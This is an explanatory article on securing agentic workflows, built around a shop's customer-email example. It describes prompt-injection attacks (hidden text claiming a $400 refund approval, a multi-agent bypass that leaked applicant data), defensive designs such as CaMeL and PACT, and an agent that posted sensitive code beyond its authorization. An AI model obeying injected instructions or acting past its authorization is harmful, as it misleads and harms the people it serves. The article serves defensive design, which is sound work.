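# Agentic workflows with a generative step: permissions, output checks and human approval

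## Workflows, agents and the step that generates content

An agentic workflow is an automated process in which software calls a generative model at one or more steps and then acts on the result, for example by sending a message, changing a record or making a payment. A generative model is a program that produces new content, such as text, images or code, in response to an input. Most of these workflows use large language models, which learn from large collections of text and write an answer piece by piece, basing each piece on the input and the text so far. A language model can answer mail that fits no template because it writes a new reply, whereas older programs pick from replies that somebody wrote beforehand. Nobody has read the new reply before the model produces it, so people add checks, restricted credentials and approvals to the workflow.

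On its own, a language model only returns content. To connect it to other systems, a developer describes a set of functions, or tools, such as "look up order" or "send email", and the arguments that each one takes. The model can then return a tool call, a structured request to run one of these functions with the arguments filled in, such as a refund of $38 on order 20418. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, explains that the model never runs the function itself. Other code reads the request, runs the function and passes the result back to the model. A workflow's code can also make a tool call directly, with the model's text as one of the arguments. In both cases, ordinary software handles the request before it takes effect, and a developer can write that software to delay or refuse the request.

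### Predefined and model-directed paths

Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang distinguished workflows from agents in Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024). In a workflow, code written in advance fixes the order of the steps, some of which call a model. In an agent, the model chooses the next step and the tools to use while the system runs. They call both "agentic systems". The software developer Simon Willison welcomed the definition in a commentary with the same title, because his main complaint about the word "agent" was that people use it in many senses and assume that everyone shares theirs. That complaint still applies, since *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) uses "agentic workflow" for a system in which a model selects tools and revises its plan as results arrive. Schluntz and Zhang would call that system an agent.

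In an agent, a program sends the model a task and a list of tools. If the model returns a tool call, the program runs it, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model returns an answer without a tool call, or when the program reaches a limit on the number of rounds. The number and order of steps are not known beforehand.

A workflow can still branch. In the pattern that Anthropic calls routing, a model sorts incoming messages into general questions, refund requests and technical problems, and its output determines which branch each message follows. A developer wrote all the branches. Another pattern is harder to classify: a central model splits a job into subtasks that nobody listed in advance and hands them to other models. Anthropic classifies this as a workflow, although it at least partly fits Anthropic's own definition of an agent.

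Many real systems combine workflows and agents. Harrison Chase (2025), in *How to think about agent frameworks*, wrote that nearly all the agentic systems his company LangChain sees in production do so, and that he would rather ask how agentic a system is than whether it is an agent. LangChain offers a framework that supports both designs, so he has an interest in making this claim. But *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports a similar pattern, in which practitioners mostly define the sequence of tasks and leave the model to work out each one. One system in that study always looks up a patient's insurance coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, with the model working on its own within each stage.

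### The shop owner's workflow

Take a shop owner who receives about 40 customer emails a day. A workflow looks up each order and has a model draft a reply, and it can send mail and issue refunds from the owner's accounts. Suppose a customer writes that a $38 kettle arrived with a cracked lid. Her email passes through eight steps:

1. Read mail. The arrival of the message starts the workflow, which takes in the sender, the subject and the text.
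2. Look up the order. Code searches the shop's records and fetches the item, the price and the delivery date.
3. Draft a reply. This is the generative step. The model receives the email and the order data, and returns a reply with a proposed refund of $38.
4. Check the draft. An output check tests the generated content before a later step may use it, for instance by comparing the proposed refund with the price the customer paid.
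5. Decide whether to stop. A rule determines whether the reply and the refund can go ahead or must wait for the owner.
6. Get approval. If they must wait, the workflow pauses and shows them to the owner, who allows, changes or refuses them.
7. Send or refund. The commit point comes just before this step takes effect. After it, the mail service delivers the reply and the payment service moves the money.
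8. Record. The workflow stores what it sent, what it paid and who approved it.

Owners can already buy most of these parts. In Google's Workspace Studio, a tool for automating office tasks, an event or a schedule starts a "flow" of steps. According to Google's *Tips to use AI steps in flows*, the model's response becomes a variable, a named placeholder that later steps can insert into a message, a document or another request to the model. If the response is going outside the organisation, Google advises users to review it in a draft and share it by hand, which puts a person at steps 6 and 7.

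Anthropic's *Claude for Small Business* describes a package of ready-made workflows, launched by the company in May 2026, that is even closer to the example. The package connects a model to the accounting, payment and mail services that small firms use. In its invoice workflow, described in Anthropic's *Using Claude for your small business*, the model ranks the overdue invoices and drafts a reminder for each, friendlier for a customer who usually pays on time and firmer for a repeat late payer. The owner then reads, edits and approves the drafts. The package now has 43 workflows, all of which start in an approval mode, according to Anthropic's *Small Business*. An owner who has come to trust a workflow can let it run on its own schedule. In the shop's sequence, that would mean removing only step 6.

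An agent could do the shop's job with the same tools. Anthropic considers customer support a natural fit for the more open-ended kind of agent, since a support case is a conversation that requires outside information and actions. The workflow's code runs in a fixed sequence, which guarantees that the model looks up the order before it requests a refund and that a check runs before a message goes out. An agent's loop guarantees neither, so the developer has to attach the check to the refund function itself to make it run whenever the model calls that function.

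### Generating and acting

Steps 3 and 7 differ in how easily a mistake can be undone. If the model misreads the customer's email and drafts an apology for a late parcel, the owner can delete the draft, or the workflow can call the model again for another. Once the mail service has delivered the apology, deleting the shop's copy does not remove the customer's, so the shop can only write again. A mistaken refund is worse, because the shop may get the money back only if the customer agrees to return it.

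Generated text can also describe an action that never happened. Writing "we have refunded your $38" in a draft email doesn't issue the refund, which requires a call to the payment service. If that call fails and the email still goes out, the shop has told the customer something false, even though the draft looked right when the owner approved it. The simplest precaution is to issue the refund first and send the email only after the payment service confirms it.

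A consequential action is one that affects people or systems outside the workflow or is hard to undo. Sending, paying, publishing and deleting are the usual cases. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives completing a purchase and sending an email as examples, and says the company often designs its agents to ask the user for a final confirmation before such actions. Anthropic's small-business package counts anything that "sends, posts, or pays" as consequential. Neither list mentions deletion, which can be the hardest action to reverse even if nobody outside the firm notices it. How far an action can be undone depends partly on design. If the shop's database keeps the old version of an entry, a wrong change to a customer's record takes a minute to repair.

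The commit point is the last moment at which someone or something can stop a consequential action, and it may come well after the approval. Suppose the owner approves the kettle refund in the morning, the customer's bank reverses the original charge at midday, and the workflow issues the refund in the afternoon. The customer has then received her money twice, even though the approval was correct when the owner gave it. Zhou and Zhang describe the same problem for messages, where a changed contact or a withdrawn approval can invalidate an email already in the queue. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) therefore places its checks at the final boundary before an external effect, where the system confirms that the action exactly matches the authorized one and that nobody has revoked the authorization.

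A generative step can have effects outside the workflow if the model runs on another company's servers or has access to tools. Many shops would use an externally hosted model, so the customer's email would leave the shop at step 3, before anyone has approved anything. Zhou and Zhang treat such a transfer as a disclosure that needs its own permission. Developers also often give a model tools to search, look things up or store notes while it writes. If the drafting model can also call the "send email" function, drafting and sending are no longer separate steps. In the shop's workflow, the drafting model has no tools. It returns a reply and an amount, and the code handles the rest.

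### Permission and authorization

The workflow acts through credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that the mail and payment services accept as proof that a request comes from the owner. Its permission is what these credentials technically let it do, and its authorization is what the owner has allowed it to do, which is usually narrower. In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) defines *P* as the set of actions that the system permits and *D*, a subset of *P*, as the set that the person assigned. A violation is a state-changing action in *P* \ *D*, the set of actions that are in *P* but not in *D*.

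Suppose the shop's credentials let the workflow send any message from the shop's address and refund any past order. The owner has told it to answer customers about their own orders and to refund up to $50 for goods that arrived damaged in the last 30 days.

| Action | In *P* | In *D* |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to the customer about her kettle | yes | yes |
| Refund her $38 | yes | yes |
| Refund $400 for an order from last year | yes | no |
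| Send one customer's address and order history to another customer | yes | no |
| Email a discount code to every past customer | yes | no |
| Change the price of the kettle in the online shop | no | no |

The discount code might well bring in sales, but it is outside *D* because the owner never assigned it. An action can exceed someone's authorization without harming anyone, and can even help complete the task. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) illustrates this with a programmer who asks an agent to diagnose an error and consult an online forum. The agent uses the programmer's account to post a reply containing sensitive code, then reports the correct fix. The programmer had authorized the agent to consult the forum but not to post there.

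*P* tends to be larger than *D* because organisations grant permissions by role, as Kanchi observes, and seldom change them, whereas they assign work task by task and may change the assignments every hour. A mail service can typically let a program send as the owner, but it has no setting that limits the program to replies about damaged kettles. *D* is also less clearly defined than *P*. If the customer paid $14 for delivery on top of the $38, a full refund comes to $52, and the owner's instruction leaves unclear whether the $50 limit covers the delivery charge. The payment service would accept a refund with or without that charge.

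The sources disagree on whether reading data can be a violation. Kanchi counts only actions that change something, so opening the files of customers who had not written to the shop would not be a violation. Zhou and Zhang say that authorization also governs access to resources, and that access to a document need not include authority to transmit it. Their wider definition suits the shop better because its records hold home addresses. They define approval as an explicit confirmation that permits a sensitive operation or expands what the person has authorized. When the owner approves the $52 refund, *D* grows by that one refund and *P* stays the same.

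Prompt injection is text in an email, page or file that a model treats as an instruction although the user did not give it. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks an agent to answer the emails that came in overnight, and one of them leads it to find the user's bank statements and send them to an attacker. Such text does not change *D*. A customer's email can supply facts about a kettle that properly influence the reply, but a line claiming that the owner has already agreed to a $400 refund does not authorize the refund. Zhou and Zhang make it a central requirement of access control for agents to separate information that may inform a decision from a source that has the authority to approve it.

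The human boundary is the line past which the workflow may not act without a person. An owner can set it with credentials, instructions or an approval gate, as the $50 refund limit shows. With credentials, the payment account rejects any larger refund whatever the model wrote, so *P* becomes smaller. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares this to a human support worker, whose employer expects that customers will sometimes mislead the worker and therefore has deterministic systems cap the refunds. With instructions, the limit is a sentence in the text that the model receives. This is easy to write and can express distinctions that no payment service offers, but *P* stays as large as before, and the limit holds only when the model follows it. With an approval gate, code outside the model holds any refund above $50 at the commit point until the owner allows,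 changes or refuses it.

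## What the generating step receives and what it returns

At step 3, the shop's workflow calls a model once for each email. Ordinary code assembles the request, sends it and reads the object the model returns. How much damage a hostile email or a faulty answer can do depends largely on which parts of that object the later steps rely on.

### One call to the model

The request contains an instruction, the order record that code fetched at step 2, and the customer's email. The developer wrote the instruction, which is the same for all 40 emails a day: answer in the shop's name, propose a refund only for goods that arrived damaged, and return the result in a set format. The email is included unedited, with the complaint about the cracked lid and whatever else the sender wrote.

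The model receives all of this as one run of text, although a stranger wrote part of it. Developers can put markers around the email, or repeat the instruction after it, to make the model less likely to obey commands in the email. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) notes that such measures generally rely on learned behaviour and provide no hard guarantee. Developers therefore have to assume that a line in the email can influence anything the model returns.

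For the kettle, the model returns this object:

```json
{
  "status": "drafted",
  "reason": "arrived_damaged",
  "proposed_refund": 38.00,
  "body": "I'm sorry that your kettle arrived with a cracked lid. We have refunded the $38 you paid."
}
```

The set format is a schema, which lists the fields and the type of value each may hold. Some model services can force the output to match a schema. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that work across several requests, uses this feature for a model without tools, which must return exactly one object and no commentary. It also instructs the model to use an explicit failure value, if the schema has one, when it can't complete the job from its inputs. In the shop, the model could give an unintelligible email the status "needs_owner", which would send it to the owner. Without that option, the model would have to give a reason and an amount even when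 it had no basis for either.

An object can match its schema and still be wrong. Santos-Grueiro (2026) points out in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* that a schema checks names and types but not whether a value is authorized. A schema that requires a refund to be a number will accept 400.00 even if only 38.00 was authorized.

### Content fields and control fields

An action's content fields, such as the body of an email, only carry material for somebody to read. Its control fields, such as the recipient, the attachment and the refund amount, determine what the action does and whom it affects. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides fields more finely, into six roles, and *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) separates "authority" fields from free text, dates and settings. Both papers treat a recipient differently from a message body.

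The main design choice at this step is to let the model write the content fields and have code fill the control fields from a record that the shop trusts:

| Field | Kind | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Message body | content | the model |
| Recipient | control | the customer's address in the order record |
| Attachment | control | none, or a return label that code creates for this order |
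| Order to refund | control | the order that code found in step 2 |
| Refund amount | control | the price in the order record |

The model's proposed refund is then used only for the comparison at step 4. If the amounts differ, code can hold the email for the owner to review.

Suppose instead that the model fills every field. A customer writes about a kettle and adds, in white text on white, that the shop's accounts department has approved $400 and wants the invoice sent to another address. The model may return a well-formed object with the attacker's address, the invoice as an attachment and a refund of $400. The same design can fail without an attacker. If a customer forwards a conversation with her sister, the model may pick the sister's address as the recipient, or it may misread a price and propose a refund of $380.

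The customer's email influences every reply the shop sends, so blocking every action that outside text has influenced would not solve this. Fan and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to the boss. The page should determine the body of the email but must not determine the recipient. They prove that a monitor that makes a single decision for the whole call must either block some legitimate actions of this kind or let some attacks through.

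PACT checks each field according to its role. In 17 constructed scenarios where the monitor knew exactly where each value came from, it allowed all the legitimate actions and blocked all the attacks. In a separate test, removing the roles reduced the share of legitimate actions allowed from 100% to 40%. Real tools don't come with perfect labels. On 20 of them, automatic labelling assigned the right role 87.1% of the time and the right origin 77.4% of the time. A shop has few enough fields for the developer to label them by hand.

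A workflow that fills the control fields from a record has to trust that record. If step 2 takes the order number from the email, a stranger can quote 20418 and make the workflow load another customer's order. Code should compare the sender with the customer on the order and, because senders can forge an address, reply only to the address on file. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) notes that a check on where a value came from still passes if an attacker has corrupted the trusted source, because the value did come from the expected place. For example, a thief who takes over a customer's account and changes the address there would receive the shop's reply. Order records can also hold text that customers typed at checkout, such as a delivery note, and that text is no more trustworthy than an email.

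The model also keeps some control over refunds because it fills in the "reason" field. If code issues a refund whenever the value is "arrived_damaged", a customer who lies about a cracked lid can get $38. She cannot get $400 or send the money to someone else, and a human clerk might believe the same lie.

### The output as untrusted input

When a model writes its answer after reading a stranger's email, the next step should treat the answer as untrusted, like the email. Santos-Grueiro tracks influence as well as copied text. If a stranger's message led the model to choose a tool, the choice counts as coming from the stranger, even if the tool's name comes from a trusted list. Text that the workflow only copies can stay in a comment or an email body as data, but it becomes untrusted input again once another agent, bot or memory system reads it and can act on it.

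Recording where text came from matters at step 8 of the shop's workflow, which records what it sent. Suppose the drafting model also writes a one-line summary for the customer's file and copies an injected instruction into it. A week later, another model reads the file to answer a new email, and the instruction appears to come from the shop's own records. Storing the summary's origin with it lets the later step treat the summary as customer text.

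Errors also accumulate without an attacker. Suppose a larger version of the workflow used a model at five steps: to sort the email, extract the order number, judge the damage, draft the reply and translate it. If each step is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, all five are right for

0.98^5 ≈ 0.904

of the emails, or about 90%. Out of 40 emails a day, about four would contain at least one error. Ten such steps would bring the figure down to about 82%.

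If the errors always fell on the same difficult emails, 98% of emails would be free of error; if they never coincided, 90% would be, so independence is close to the worst case. A draft about the wrong order is wrong however well the model writes, so the chance that all five steps are right is the chance that the first is right, times the chance that the second is right given a correct first, and so on. If the developer measured each step on correct inputs, as is common in testing, the product of the five measured rates is therefore exact without assuming independence. Replacing three of the five model steps with reliable code would raise the result to about 96%, and checks on the draft can catch some of the remaining errors.

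### Fixing the plan before reading the mail

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) assume there is always a risk that a model will follow an injected instruction. They argue that once the model has read untrusted text, the surrounding system should make it impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. They describe six patterns that do this to different degrees, and each makes the agent somewhat less flexible.

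The most restrictive design is the action selector, in which the model only chooses from a list of predefined actions and never receives their results. A shop could let the model choose among a dozen standard replies. An injected line could then at worst make the model choose the wrong reply, but the shop would lose the newly written answers it wanted a model for.

In plan-then-execute, the system fixes the list of actions before it reads any outside data. For example, an assistant asked to send today's schedule to the boss commits to reading the calendar and sending one email to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry cannot add a third action, but it can change what the email says. The shop's workflow already has a fixed plan, but that alone does not protect the control fields. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn in their case study of an email assistant that untrusted data can still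 influence the recipients when the plan does not specify them.

Another pattern, map-reduce, processes each document in a separate, isolated call and restricts the answer, for example to whether a file is an invoice. A malicious file can then change only its own classification. The shop gets part of this benefit by making a separate call for each email. If the developer put all 40 emails into one request to save money, a single hostile email could affect the other 39 replies.

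Context minimization removes the customer's words once the system has extracted what it needs. In the shop, one call could reduce the email to "arrived_damaged", and a second could write the reply from that value and the order record alone. Injected text would never reach the second call, but the reply could no longer mention the cracked lid.

The remaining two patterns use separate models for planning and for reading untrusted text. In the dual LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model can use tools but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model without tools reads that text, and its answer goes into a named variable. The privileged model can refer to the variable, for instance as the body of an email, without receiving its contents, and ordinary code inserts the contents when it calls the tool.

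This prevents an injected instruction from calling a tool, but the instruction can still change the text that the plan sends. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example in which an injected instruction makes the quarantined model quote private notes in a reply, and the plan sends the reply as intended. Adding privacy labels stops the leak, but in that example the monitor also blocks a legitimate reply, because every reply computed from the notes counts as private. The shop can avoid the problem more simply by giving the drafting model only the order in question, so that it has no other customer's data to reveal.

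### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues developed the last pattern, code-then-execute, in CaMeL, a system they presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe it, the privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. For the shop, it might look like this in simplified form:

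```python
email = read_mail(message_id)
order = look_up_order(email.sender)
body  = quarantined_model("Draft a reply", email, order)
send_email(order.customer_email, body)
```

An interpreter runs the program and tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. A computed value inherits the tags of its inputs, so *body* carries the tags of both the email and the order. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call. A policy for *send_email* could accept a body that came from the customer's message but reject a recipient that came from it. Outside data can still affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it cannot add new ones.

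The protection can fail when one system passes its output to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each running CaMeL without data policies, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. They then asked the agents to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague on Slack. The first two agents followed their plans. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as trusted and also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address. Their remedy passes instructions and data through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channels.

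### What the separation costs

Researchers usually measure the drawbacks of such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, messaging, banking and travel tasks. It also has versions with hostile instructions planted in what the tools return. Xu and colleagues ran CaMeL's published code on 15 openly available models, most of them small. With CaMeL, the models completed 24.9% of the tasks when there was no attack, compared with 59.4% without it. CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935 attacks, compared with 2,322 for the undefended models, and used more than three times as much text per task.

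Much of the lost work was due to the privileged model writing programs that did not run. This happened in more than 15% of attempts with eight of the 15 models, and in 68% with one of them. A developer can avoid these failures by writing and testing the shop's program once.

Peters-Gill and colleagues, who build on CaMeL, say it lost comparatively little performance in earlier AgentDojo tests, and they expect the loss to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. The less favourable measurements come from researchers who propose competing systems and had to adapt CaMeL to their own test setups. Still, three groups found similar completion rates for CaMeL, between about 25% and 31% (see the table).

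*SecureClaw* (2026) and *Kairos* (2026) describe two of the newer systems. PACT applies its field-by-field rules while the agent runs, so the agent can change its plan. CapLite returns to a fixed plan. A model that sees only the user's request decides in advance on every action that changes something, and code then requires each recipient, amount or other authority field to match a value that the user stated.

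| Defence | Source | Tasks completed without attack | Same agent, no defence | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Xu and colleagues | 24.9% | 59.4% | 20 of 13,935 |
| CapLite | Xu and colleagues | 28.1% | 59.4% | 0 of 13,935 |
| CaMeL | Fan and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | 30.9% | 59.8% | 0 of 27 |
| PACT | Fan and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | 46.4% | 59.8% | 0 of 27 |
| CaMeL | *SecureClaw* | 29.9% | – | 0 of 629 |
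| SecureClaw | *SecureClaw* | 60.8% | – | 4 of 629 |
| Kairos | *Kairos*, GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 82.7% | 2.7% |

Only rows from the same source are directly comparable, since the models and attacks differ. PACT's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-4o-mini resisted 24 of Fan and colleagues' 27 injected goals with no defence. *Kairos* used a harder test, with attacks optimised against its system, and 8.8% of those succeeded, compared with 52.4% when there was no defence.

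Under CapLite's rule, every refund would need the owner's confirmation, because she sets up the workflow once and never states the customer's address or the $38. To avoid this, the shop has to accept the order record as a second source of authority. CapLite also leaves the message body unrestricted, and Fan and colleagues likewise say that PACT does not cover harmful text in a permitted content field. A customer could still get an insult or a misleading link into a reply that goes to the right address.

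CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, adds a check of the whole program before any tool runs. It can enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before a computer is cut off from the network. A similar rule for the shop would require issuing the refund before sending the email that mentions it. The method simplifies loops, which can make it reject safe programs.

Fixed plans suit predictable work best. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested defences on more open-ended tasks, where GPT-4o without a defence completed about half while under attack. Every defence built around GPT-4o sharply reduced task completion, though most had kept it above 50% on AgentDojo. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the separation to agents that operate a screen, and finds that a fake cookie banner can still mislead them. A customer who invents damage can mislead the shop's refund branch in the same way.

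### Sampling in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol is an open standard for connecting an application that runs a model (the client) to servers that offer data and tools. Normally the client sends requests to the server, but a feature called sampling lets the server request generated text from a model through the client. The server doesn't need an access key for the model, and the user can see both the prompt and the output.

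Suppose the shop's order system is such a server and offers a tool that summarises complaints. When the owner's application calls the tool, the server returns a prompt and requests a generation before it completes the call. Under Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026), the client shows the prompt to the owner, who can approve, edit or refuse it. The client then sends it to a model and shows her the result, which she can approve or change. After that, the client repeats its original call with the approved text attached. The server can suggest a model and supply standing instructions for it, but the client chooses the model and may alter or ignore those instructions.

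By reviewing the prompt, the owner can see which customer data would go to the model and may also spot an injected line. She can then review the result and correct the summary before the server receives it. Neither review covers what the server does with the text afterwards, such as storing it or sending it to someone.

The specification recommends these reviews but doesn't require them. It says there "SHOULD always" be a human in the loop who can deny a request, and "should" is weaker than "must" in specifications of this kind. It also lets client developers decide what form the review takes. The Model Context Protocol already used the same wording in November 2024.

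The specification's 28 July 2026 version deprecates sampling. Sampling will remain in the specification for at least twelve months, but new software should not adopt it, and existing software should switch to calling model providers directly. A server that makes this switch no longer passes its prompts and results through the owner's client, so a developer who wants the owner to review them has to build that review separately.

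## Checking the generated text before it is used

For the kettle email, the model has returned a status, a reason, a proposed refund of $38 and a two-sentence reply. Step 4 of the shop's workflow tests all of this before a later step may use it. Code first runs quick, exact tests to check that the output has the right form, the facts in the reply are correct and the content follows the owner's rules. A second model then assesses what code cannot test. If the draft fails, the workflow asks for a new one. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it stops and leaves the email to the owner.

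### Form

A form check tests whether every field is present and has the right type, whether the reason is on the list of allowed values, and whether the reply is a sensible length. It catches an empty reply, a refund written as "thirty-eight dollars", and a reply that repeats one paragraph over and over.

Developers can prevent most of these faults with constrained decoding. A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and constrained decoding blocks every token that would break the schema at that point. The answer will therefore match the schema unless a length limit cuts it off. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested this on five small models and 14 tasks. Between 78.6% and 100% of each model's answers matched the schema without the constraint, and all of them matched with it.

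Incorrect outputs still passed the checks. One task required two tool calls, a web search and an email. The smallest model returned only the search, which the schema allowed because it required only one call. Another model returned both calls, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Chavan's scoring gave that answer full marks because it checked only whether the arguments were present.

Larger models show the same gap. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting records from articles and from transcripts of scanned pages and meetings. GPT-5.4 matched the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values and 46.9% of its complete records were exactly right. The scoring is strict and counts "United States" as wrong where the answer key has "American". The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning where they could,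 and their company has its own model in the ranking. A shop that asks for only one reason and one amount should see fewer errors, but it can't confirm this by checking that every object matches the schema.

*The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls this failure "wrong answer, valid schema" and argues that a strict format can contribute to it. A small model may need to write down intermediate steps, and the schema may leave no room for them. Anthropic similarly advises developers to give a model enough tokens to "think" before it commits to an answer. In the shop's schema, a free-text notes field before the reason and the amount would provide that room, as long as no later step uses the notes.

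### Facts in the record

Next, code extracts the order number, amounts and dates from the reply and compares them with the order record. The kettle draft passes because the $38 in it matches what the customer paid. A reply with $83 or a delivery date in the wrong month would fail.

Gupta (2026), in *VERITYGATE*, built a checker of this kind for a program that recommends credit cards and has a model explain the choice. The model must list the evidence, names and numbers behind each claim, and code looks them up in the program's output. Over 150 cases, the code reported 388 number errors for GPT-4o-mini and none for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of these were only formatting differences, because the code treated 2400.0 and 2400.00 as different numbers. In a sample of 25 claims, the code rejected four that all three human raters accepted, mainly because of such differences. A shop can avoid these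 mistakes by converting every amount to cents before comparing.

Gupta's checker also let through a claim that all three raters rejected. The model had listed no names or numbers for that claim, so the code had nothing to look up. The shop's code should therefore search the text of the reply for names and numbers instead of relying on the model's list.

A check that accepts any number in the record can miss a number used in the wrong context. If the customer paid $14 for delivery, for example, it would pass "We have refunded the $14 you paid for the kettle". Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, therefore also look for the value next to an expected label, such as "Total due". In their worked example, a total of €1,234.56 gets a confidence of 1.00, and the same total with two digits swapped gets 0.30.

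Matching everything in a text works less well than matching a few known fields. Răduță and colleagues tested a simple version of their method on 2,700 answers by older models, in which people had marked the unsupported passages. For texts written from a structured record, as in the shop's case, the method caught 95.2% of the faulty answers, and 65.4% of its flags were right. But the reported rates imply that about 64% of these texts were faulty. They also imply that the method flagged about 93% of all these texts, including about 90% of the faultless ones, so it did little better than flagging everything.

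Comparing facts also misses whatever the reply leaves out. A draft that apologises for the cracked lid but never mentions the refund would pass, because it contains nothing false. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) scored texts on whether the source supported them and how many of the required facts they included, and found that scoring support alone rewards models for saying less. Coverage can also depend on the language. DeepSeek's model included 76% of the facts in English and 50% in Portuguese. The shop can add a rule that a reply must state the amount whenever the object proposes a refund.

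The record can't confirm the words "We have refunded" either, because the workflow issues the refund only at step 7, just before it sends the email.

### Personal data, secrets and promises

Content rules cover what a reply may not contain even when it is accurate. Code can search for card numbers, passwords and access keys by their patterns. It can also require every email address, phone number and link in the reply to be on a short list of those belonging to the shop or this customer. A list of permitted links blocks misleading links that nobody anticipated, which matters because defences such as PACT and CapLite do not check the message body.

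Patterns do not capture meaning. "Your neighbour at number 12 had the same problem" discloses something about another customer without matching any pattern for personal data, while a 16-digit parcel number can look like a card number. Promises are even harder to detect this way. A search for the word "promise" would miss "You'll have your money back by Friday" and flag "we can't promise a date".

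A careless promise can cost the sender money. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned an answer from the chatbot on the airline's website. Jake Moffatt had asked it about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The airline's policy page, which the answer linked to, ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for $1,630.36 and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused to refund the difference between what he had paid and the reduced fare.

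The Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for information from its chatbot, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. The link to the correct page did not excuse the airline, since a customer had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement on which someone reasonably relies, and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages. The damages covered the loss caused by the chatbot's statement, which did not become a term of the contract. Air Canada never explained how its chatbot worked, so a generative model may not have written the answer, but the tribunal's reasoning would apply either way.

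Courts have also ruled on AI-generated text in legal filings. Gupta cites a February 2025 case in which a United States court sanctioned three attorneys over a motion that relied on nine cases, eight of them invented by AI. By May 2026, a public database listed more than 1,400 rulings on such filings. Lawyers owe a court different duties from those a shop owes its customers, but here too the court held the people who submitted the text responsible for it.

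Comparing the chatbot's answer with Moffatt's booking would not have exposed the error, because the false sentence was about policy. Checking such sentences also requires the written policy. For the shop, it is simpler to have the owner write the sentences about deadlines and return conditions and have code insert them. The checks can then reject any draft in which the model adds its own conditions.

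### A second model as judge

Some faults show up only when the draft is read for meaning, such as a promise in unusual words, a sarcastic tone, or an answer to a question the customer didn't ask. To catch these, the workflow can send the draft, the customer's email and the order record to a second model with a list of questions, such as whether the reply promises anything beyond the refund. The second model returns a pass or a fail for each question. Anthropic finds that screening in a separate call tends to work better than answering and screening in the same call.

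The judge also reads the stranger's email, so an injected line can influence its verdict. A pass from the judge should therefore never override a failure in the code's checks.

The shop's judge should also see one draft at a time, together with the record. Gupta had GPT-4o compare pairs of explanations without showing it the evidence behind them. It chose the first explanation in 83% of 300 calls, and it changed its verdict in 66% of the pairs when the order changed. On average, it preferred unchecked explanations to those that had passed the code's checks.

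### What a catch rate means

The following numbers are illustrative. Over 25 days the shop's model writes 1,000 drafts, of which 50 are bad. A check catches 80% of the bad drafts and wrongly flags 4% of the good ones.

| | Pass | Held | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad drafts | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Good drafts | 912 | 38 | 950 |
| All drafts | 922 | 78 | 1,000 |

Ten bad drafts get through, which is about 1.1% of everything that passes, compared with 5% before the check. The owner finds about three held drafts a day, and nearly half of them are fine. In general, if a share *b* of drafts is bad, and the check catches a share *c* of the bad ones and wrongly flags a share *f* of the good ones, the bad share of what passes is

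b(1 − c) / [b(1 − c) + (1 − b)(1 − f)].

How often a flag is right depends heavily on *b*. If only five of the 1,000 drafts were bad, the same check would catch four of them and still hold about 40 good ones, so only one flag in eleven would be right. An owner who has seen ten false alarms in a row may stop reading the held drafts carefully.

### Measured catch rates

*HalluPeer* (2026) tested detectors under similar conditions, on 1,161 real peer reviews of scientific papers in which experts had found 20 unsupported or invented statements. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 85% of these and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the other reviews. An openly available model, Qwen3-32B, caught all 20 after additional training on the task, but it wrongly flagged 22.1% of the other reviews, so its users would have had to read 272 reviews to find the 20.

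*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used a verifier that checks individual claims against source documents. The verifier caught 85.8% of the claims that people had marked as unsupported, but most of the claims it flagged were not among them.

| Check | Material | Share that was bad | Bad items caught | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | peer reviews (*HalluPeer*) | 1.7% | 85% | 85% |
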